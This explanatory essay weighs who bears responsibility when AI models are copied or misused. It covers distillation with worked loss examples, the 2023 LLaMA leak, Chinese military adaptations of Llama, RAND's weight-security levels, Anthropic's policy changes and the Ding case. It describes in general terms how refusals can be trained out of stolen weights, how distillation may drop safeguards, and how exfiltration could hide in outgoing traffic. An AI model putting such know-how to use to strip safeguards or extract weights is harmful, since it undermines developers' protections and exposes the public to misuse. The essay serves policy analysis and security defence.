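# Who is responsible when an AI model's capabilities are copied or misused: developers, users and governments

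## How a model's capabilities get copied, and what it means to be responsible

A large AI model's capabilities can spread beyond the company that built it. Someone can steal the model, a competitor can train another model on its answers, or the company can publish it for anyone to alter. People can also use a model for crime without copying it. When harm follows, several parties have usually contributed to it, and they tend to disagree about who is responsible.

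In autumn 2026, intruders broke into a series of South Korean financial firms. By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike traced several of the breaches to one unidentified hacker, who used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that uses AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses. The hacker relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and also used the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic (The Korea Times, 2026, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*). A month earlier, three US agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of building their models partly by extracting capabilities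 from American ones (Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). Responsibility for the stolen records could lie with the hacker, ARTEX's developers, DeepSeek, the American labs whose models DeepSeek allegedly learned from, the banks, or a government that could have intervened.

### Weights, safeguards and the routes out

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further without asking the developer. Companies keep the weights of a hosted model on their own servers or a cloud provider's, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

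Developers protect their models with two kinds of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they control access to it through measures such as usage monitoring, identity checks and account bans. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets them too, but can remove them with further training. The access controls work only while the developer or its cloud partner runs the service, so they don't apply to a stolen copy.

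| Route | What the taker gets | Do safeguards come along? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak by someone given access | The weights | Refusals do, until someone trains them out; monitoring and bans do not | No, once copies circulate |
| Theft by an insider or intruder | The weights | As with a leak | Only by recovering every copy |
| Training on outputs | A different model with some of the same abilities | Monitoring does not; refusals do so unreliably | The provider can close the accounts, but the new model keeps what it learned |
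| Open release, then modification | The weights, with the developer's consent | Refusals do, until someone trains them out | No; the developer can only stop distributing |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Answers and actions, but no copy | All stay in place, though a user may get around them | The provider can ban the user; the harm remains |

People who get a model through a leak, a theft or an open release can do much the same things with it afterwards. The three cases differ in what the developer chose, which matters a good deal for blame. Misuse of a hosted model is the only case in which the developer can still watch and intervene while the harm is happening. Training another model on a model's outputs is harder to classify, because nobody takes the model itself.

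### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to pass what a large, slow model had learned to a small one that would need less computation to run for many users, and companies still distill their own models for that purpose.

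In the classic form the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. For example, a teacher completing "She parked the …" might give *car*, *truck* and *carrot* logits of 6, 2 and −2. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The flatter distribution makes it plain that *truck* is a much better wrong answer than *carrot*, and this ranking of wrong answers contains much of what the teacher has learned about how words and things relate.

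The student then trains to minimise a loss with two parts, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened distribution is from the teacher's and equals zero only when they match. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct word $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A higher temperature shrinks the training signal from the first part, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

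Suppose the student's logits are 6, 0 and 0, so that it gives *car* a high probability but rates *truck* and *carrot* as equally likely. Its cross-entropy is about 0.005, which is close to perfect and lower than the teacher's 0.018. The first part of the loss, at $T=4$ and before weighting, is about 0.62, so nearly everything this student still has to learn is in the soft probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large network's soft probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

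Today people use the word more loosely. The copier usually sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the written answers, and trains the student to make those answers likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this follows from the classic method when only text is visible. The teacher's distribution reduces to a single word with probability 1, and the loss becomes that of ordinary training on example text. In the parking example, the student would read *car* about 98 times in 100, *truck* about twice, and *carrot* once in some 3,000 answers. The student can still recover the information about wrong answers, but only from a great many samples. An advantage of written answers is that they can run to hundreds of words and lay out a whole method of solving a problem.

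The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using its model Claude this way.

Outsiders mostly have to work with text and grades because the interfaces return few or no probabilities. Matching distributions properly requires the teacher's probability for every word in its vocabulary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of 710 working model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Only 164 of them (23%) returned any probabilities, and none returned more than the top 20. OpenAI's and Google's own interfaces have the same limit of 20, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), while Anthropic's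 public interface returned none for Claude when *LLMbench* (2026) appeared. A copier can therefore sometimes get some of the probabilities, but different models split text into different units, so the two models' probabilities do not line up neatly.

Much of a model's capability can be copied from its text output alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its answers passed for the teacher's. A student with 14 billion weights, small by current standards, became comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on one set of chat prompts with another model as judge. This is far from showing that the two are equal in general. A White House memorandum of April 2026 likewise said that the copies fall short of the originals' full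 capabilities and sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Much distillation is ordinary and permitted. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry standard in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" and would use "abuse" or "jailbreaking" for cases where a company fakes identities or tricks a model into revealing hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, similarly objects to the word "theft", since the distiller never sees the teacher model's weights. This seems right as a description of the technique, but whether a particular copier had permission is a separate question, and providers' terms generally forbid using their models to build competing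 ones.

Copies made by distillation may lose the original model's safeguards, though this is less certain than the companies suggest. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep them, and *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of the same thing. Both organizations have a commercial interest in making this claim. Some outside evidence supports them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken refusals that the student model already had.

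Other traits do carry over to the copy. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and had both answer the same reasoning questions, none of them about safety. They then trained student models on only the correct answers. The cautious teacher's student avoided the harmful option in 59% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for the other teacher's student. Refusal of harmful requests followed no consistent pattern, and the effects were weaker with a second family of teachers. A developer who copies a model may therefore reproduce some of its dispositions without its refusals, and has to build any safeguards separately.

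### The parties

The developer trains the original model, decides whether to publish the weights, and sets the terms and safeguards. A cloud host may run the model on the developer's behalf. A reseller sells access to it, sometimes through a network of accounts that hides the real customers, so the reseller may know things about them that the developer cannot see. The copier takes the weights or trains on the outputs. The person who does the harm may never have dealt with the developer. One company can have two of these roles. DeepSeek allegedly copied American models, and it also developed the model that the hacker in Korea used.

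The developer's government can prosecute, impose sanctions, restrict exports and pass on intelligence about intruders. Of these, a company can only share what it knows. The copier's government has authority over the copier and can investigate, tolerate or encourage it. Victims' choices matter too, since a bank, for example, decides how well to guard its customers' records.

### Four senses of "responsible"

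The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used "responsible" in a different sense in almost every sentence of a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's distinctions to AI, and four of them matter here.

A party can be responsible in the sense that it caused the harm. Porter and colleagues suggest a lenient test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Many parties can meet this test for the same harm.

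A party deserves blame for a harm only if it was a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack. The driver causes the crash but deserves no blame for it.

The law sets its own conditions for when someone owes compensation. Negligence, the most common ground, requires a failure to take reasonable care. Some rules require no fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe, and an employer may have to pay for harm caused by an employee.

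The duty to prevent the harm next time comes with a party's role, so it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong but is well placed to act. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be clear, and achievable with the means the party has. It would be unreasonable, for example, to require an AI developer to stop an intruder whom only an intelligence service could detect.

In the Korean case, the four kinds of responsibility do not all fall on the same party. The hacker caused the breaches and deserves the blame. DeepSeek and ARTEX's developers may also be causes if the attack needed their products to succeed, but blaming them would take a further argument about what they could have foreseen and done differently. A bank that had left a known vulnerability unfixed would also be a cause. Nobody has identified the hacker, so victims calling for compensation are likely to seek it from the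 firms that held their data. Preventing future breaches is partly the responsibility of financial firms. Regulators found security deficiencies, including missing updates, at 130 of the 555 they reviewed, and Park describes plans to hold chief executives and boards more accountable.

Porter and colleagues warn that blame and liability often fall on whoever is easiest to reach. Their examples are people at the end of the chain from developer to user, such as the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver alone faced criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. When someone copies or misuses an AI model, blame may well fall on the developer instead, because the developer is easy to find and has money, while the person who copied or misused the model is often anonymous or abroad.

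## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, was one of the first developers to take public blame for losing control of a model. In March 2023 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. It was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

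### The release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. OpenAI and Google were keeping their newest models on their own servers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) focused on another obstacle for researchers, the computing power needed to train and run large models. Meta argued that few people outside industry had enough of it to study the models fully, which limited researchers' understanding of how the models work and held back efforts to reduce bias, toxicity and misinformation. LLaMA was small enough for a university to study and retrain, yet CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that it equalled or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, in benchmark tests.

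Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case whether to give them the files. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed recipients to use the model only for non-commercial research and barred them from transferring the licence or using the model for military purposes or surveillance.

The 4chan post came on March 3, one week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. It contained a torrent, a file that lets people download data from one another's computers instead of from a central server, so no single company can delete the data. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

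Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company also sent takedown requests. On March 20 a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of llama-dl. Such notices work on companies that comply with US copyright law, but they had no effect on the people sharing the torrent.

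### The senators' letter

Critics disagreed about what Meta had done wrong. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, thought it had distributed the model too freely and predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was more sympathetic to Meta's attempt at compromise, but told CyberScoop that the company had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no proper access, while anyone malicious who looked for the model could find it.

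On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak regrettable but predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that, given how little protection Meta had built into the release, it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have anticipated abuse. They saw no sign of a meaningful risk assessment and complained that Meta had published far less about its testing than OpenAI had about GPT-4.

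They also objected to the model itself because LLaMA wrote a note in which the user pretends to be someone's son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This is a fair criticism of Meta's preparation, though a determined fraudster could have trained any refusals out of a leaked copy.

The senators accepted much of the case for openness, agreeing that outside experts can find flaws in an open model and that open models keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their main objection was that when people abuse a model anyone can download, the company cannot correct it as it could a model on its own servers.

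They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine questions. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or in a restricted environment on its own computers, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to release. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data, which had little to do with the leak.

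Meta does not seem to have published any answers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach". In a podcast interview that month, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he argued that LLaMA was much smaller than the leading models from OpenAI and Google, and that openness was the best way to get feedback on safety. He added that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence. A week after the letter, VentureBeat cited a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version of the model.

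Others defended the release more directly. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, did not consider it an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not much bigger than models already available. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages. He also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because he ran Together, a company working on open models. Jack Clark, who had warned in March that each widely distributed model carried the risk of someone finding a dangerous feature in it, had an opposing interest as a co-founder of Anthropic.

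### How much Meta could have prevented

Stricter vetting would probably not have prevented the leak. It takes only one person to leak a file, so the number of people who have it matters as much as how trustworthy they are. If $n$ people have the file and each independently has a probability $p$ of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

As an illustration, if Meta had approved 500 people and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the probability of a leak would have been 92%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would have lowered that probability to 71%, and even a tenfold reduction would have left it at 22%. Giving the weights to only 20 people, with no improvement in vetting, would have lowered it to about 10%. Vetting also does little to stop someone from hacking a trustworthy researcher's computer.

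The senators' suggestion of an API or a restricted environment would have protected the weights better, because Meta would have kept them on its own systems. Meta would still have had to guard against theft from those systems. But researchers can't inspect or retrain a model through an ordinary API, and Meta wanted them to do both. A restricted environment could have allowed some of this work if Meta had provided the staff and computing power.

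So Meta could have foreseen the leak and had a way to avoid it, which meets two of the conditions for blame. It is less clear whether Meta also breached a duty of care. Manning pointed out that no legislation covered the subject and that researchers had no strong norm, and Meta said it had shared earlier language models in the same way. It would be fair to blame Meta for relying on an approval form to keep the model from spreading, but a more serious charge would need evidence that the company should have expected grave harm.

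There is little evidence of such harm. The senators could name only two concrete problems. Some people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from the model, after it gave false and troubling answers. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a major crime to the leaked weights since then. This is weak evidence that the weights weren't used for spam or fraud, since people can rarely tell which model wrote a scam message, but a catastrophe would have been hard to miss.

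Without the leak, criminals would also soon have had an alternative. By June a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights that Manning considered better than LLaMA. He concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of language models. That seems right over a year or two, though the leak made a model of this quality available to everyone about three months earlier.

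Researchers and hobbyists used LLaMA to build chatbots such as Vicuna and OpenAssistant, and rewrote the software so that the model could run on a laptop. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that opposes unlimited open release, credits the Llama models with helping independent researchers study alignment and interpretability in *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024). Not all of these benefits came from the leak, since the Stanford team behind Alpaca had Meta's permission to use the weights, and later researchers could use the versions that Meta published openly.

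### Open release and the Chinese military

In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available free to the public. Zuckerberg said this would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). The dispute then moved from how well Meta had guarded the weights to whether it should publish them at all. Meta could not realistically vet the users. People downloaded Llama 3 more than 1.2 million times within a week of its release in 2024, Meta (2024) told the US Copyright Office. The company relied instead on its terms of use, which prohibited uses including military, warfare and espionage applications.

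On November 1, 2024, the news agency Reuters reported that six researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Some of them worked at two institutions under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had been put into service.

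The technical results were modest. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model further on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B on four measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. That shows some improvement at answering questions about military subjects, but matching words is a poor test of whether an answer is correct, let alone useful to a commander. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is somewhat unfair, because adapting an existing model takes far less data than building one, which is a large part of why published weights are valuable.

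Early reports gave conflicting details about which model the researchers had used to build ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang identified it as Llama 2, released in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July. Zhang and colleagues call it LLaMA-13B, the name of the original, restricted model. Haver (2025) also calls it Llama 13B in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future. ChatBIT therefore probably did not result from Meta's decision to publish Llama 2. Its makers may have received the weights from Meta as approved researchers or downloaded the leaked copy. If they used the leaked copy, ChatBIT would be perhaps the most troubling known consequence of the leak.

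Other Chinese defence researchers did use the openly published model. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes work at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system adjusted the tactics. In one simulation, this raised the jamming strategy's score by roughly 25–31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises.

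Meta replied that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement printed in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a spokesperson also called the role of "a single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. In a longer version sent to Gizmodo, the company added that Chinese firms were releasing open models at least as fast as American firms. Within days, Meta announced that US national security agencies could use Llama (Fortune, 2024).

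Meta's argument served its own interests, but later evidence supports much of it. Haver judged that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and that Chinese military and defence organisations had very likely also used models from Alibaba and OpenAI. They would have had language models even if Meta had not published Llama. The argument is weaker for a future model that is well ahead of anything China can build. For this reason, the Foundation for American Innovation thought ChatBIT unimportant but considered Meta's plan to keep publishing ever more powerful models a grave mistake.

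### What a licence can do

A licence mainly restrains people who have something to lose. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, even though anyone could already download LLaMA, the underlying model. Zuckerberg said that companies had largely respected the ban on commercial use. A business with customers and assets in the United States has good reason to comply, because Meta can sue it. The licence also gave Meta grounds for asking websites to remove copies.

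Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and they do not work well against the PLA. Meta would first have to detect the violation, and outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. The 2023 licence terminates automatically when a user breaks its terms, but the user still has the file. Lawsuits under it go to courts in San Mateo County, California. Even if Meta won there, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against China's own military, which is hard to imagine.

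A licence does not necessarily protect the developer from blame. In the 2023 agreement, Meta disclaimed liability for damages and required users to cover its losses if their conduct led to a claim. But a fraud victim who never used LLaMA did not agree to these terms, and Meta cannot recover its losses from a criminal it cannot identify. The ban on military use shows that the PLA researchers acted without permission, so they are responsible for breaking the terms. It is much weaker evidence that Meta took enough care, because the company knew when it published the weights that it had no practical way to enforce the ban abroad.

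Export controls are a stronger tool for a government, because it can punish the American company that releases a model instead of pursuing the foreign user. In November 2024 Congress was considering the ENFORCE Act, which would authorise such controls on AI models that make it much easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. Meta was lobbying against it. Even these controls would have to apply before a model is published, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

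## Protecting weights from theft: what a company can do and what needs a government

Meta lost control of its weights after giving them to outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can still lose them to employees or intruders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

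There have been near misses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was releasing only to selected users, through access the company had given a contractor. Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence that weights are secure than it seems, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed national security experts, many of whom said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

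### RAND's five levels

The study has become the usual reference on the subject. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets.

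RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and each class can do everything the class below it can. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system meets a given level if it would probably stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
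| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access; several people must approve sensitive actions; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while the model runs; vetting of investors |
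| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; equipment made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

The same state could be behind an attack in either of the top two classes, depending on how badly it wants the model. RAND's SL4 is aimed at operations that a leading institution can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 at the handful that a government puts ahead of everything else.

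RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers are independent and an attacker has a probability $q$ of getting through each one, the probability of getting through all $k$ is $q^k$. For an attacker with an even chance at each layer, that is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But an attacker who could make 100 separate attempts against the eight layers would still have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company also has to notice failed attempts and respond. Real layers are also rarely independent. For example, one flaw in login software that several layers share could open them all.

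A company can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its network, because weights are very large files. One terabyte, a plausible size for a leading model in 2024, takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. At one megabyte per second, it takes more than 11 days, which gives the company a chance to notice.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work in practice, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a popular service sends its customers a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each. Any limit must allow four megabytes per second, so a thief who used the whole allowance would have the terabyte in three days. A thief who had to hide in 1% of the traffic would need more than nine months. The limit therefore helps a great deal if the company also monitors outgoing data, but much less otherwise.

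### Why the top level was out of reach

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Companies that sell access to a model have to connect it to the internet, and RAND believed that no combination of existing products and standard practices could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Some of the measures could take years to put in place.

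Companies also lack knowledge that intelligence agencies have. A leading state can collect software flaws that the makers don't know about, and may be years ahead of public research. Once it has paid for tools to exploit these flaws, it can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND therefore thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts agreed closely on the first two levels and much less on the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed compromises, and a company that met every item on the SL5 list could still have its weights stolen.

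Others have since worked on what was missing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models, using devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators cannot easily change. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5, the top level, into requirements for AI data centres.

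Turning a design into a working building takes much more work, though, and some companies may have struggled to meet much lower security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, which SL2 rules out. The speaker also noted that companies do not publish which level they have reached.

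### What Anthropic promised, and how the promise changed

Anthropic's promises show how hard it is for a company to commit in advance to a level of security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023, under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

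In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic said the security half was meant to protect weights from non-state attackers. That half included limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and control over what software runs on employees' computers.

That same month the company narrowed the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but insiders were among the threats that worried RAND's experts most. Given the timing, Anthropic may have fitted the promise to what it could deliver. Still, outsiders are better off with an honest exclusion than with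 a broad promise the company cannot keep.

A larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In the earlier policy, Anthropic had already acknowledged that one company might not be able to defend against states, and had assumed that governments would step in as the risks grew, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. Anthropic reassessed that assumption in the new version.

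Other parts of the policy became stronger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for published risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The company can revise the goals, but it says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it will try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it has failed to meet it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that this left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic now only has to make an argument that it finds convincing. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the earlier policy as an explicit commitment. These critics have a point, because anyone who had relied on Anthropic to stop if its security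 fell short can no longer do so. Reports and reviews make it easier to see whether the company is taking care, but they don't oblige it to do anything in particular when it isn't.

### The Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was of information about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). They would have helped someone build a system for training models.

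While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. His lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

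In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power.

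In June, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). In August he threw out the espionage convictions, writing that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to have government ties and that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

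Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered restitution of nearly $190,000, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. That sentence might do little to deter an engineer who hopes to found a valuable company.

The State Department then acted without having to prove espionage. On October 19, it announced sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law that covers foreign parties that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from making significant investments in all five, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

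Prosecutors did not charge Google, which says it cooperated with the investigation (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The company detected and reported the theft, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that the ruling does not show that Google's security was adequate. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and he could still download them eight months after he stopped.

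Weights should be easier to protect than the documents Ding took. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to perhaps six megabytes, which could be sent out in six seconds under a limit of one megabyte per second. Many engineers also need such documents for their work, while few need a complete copy of the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the five levels to this kind of know-how, adds that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

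### Should a company build what it cannot protect?

A company deserves blame for a theft only if it could have acted otherwise, so it has a good excuse when a determined state steals its model's weights. RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies, which specialise in secrecy, have suffered severe breaches. Its list of possible attacks includes a military takeover of the data centre, which no private company is expected to repel. A company also cannot lawfully retaliate against a foreign government, so it can do little to deter the next attempt.

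A company that cannot protect a dangerous model could still decide not to build it, so the difficulty of protecting the model does not excuse a company that builds it anyway. Anthropic accepted a version of this argument when it promised to pause if its protections fell short.

The usual argument against careful companies stopping, that careless ones will build the same thing anyway, has some force but is weaker for theft than for other risks. If a state can steal the model, getting ahead of rivals does little for safety, because the company is also building the model for that state, perhaps years before the state could have built one itself.

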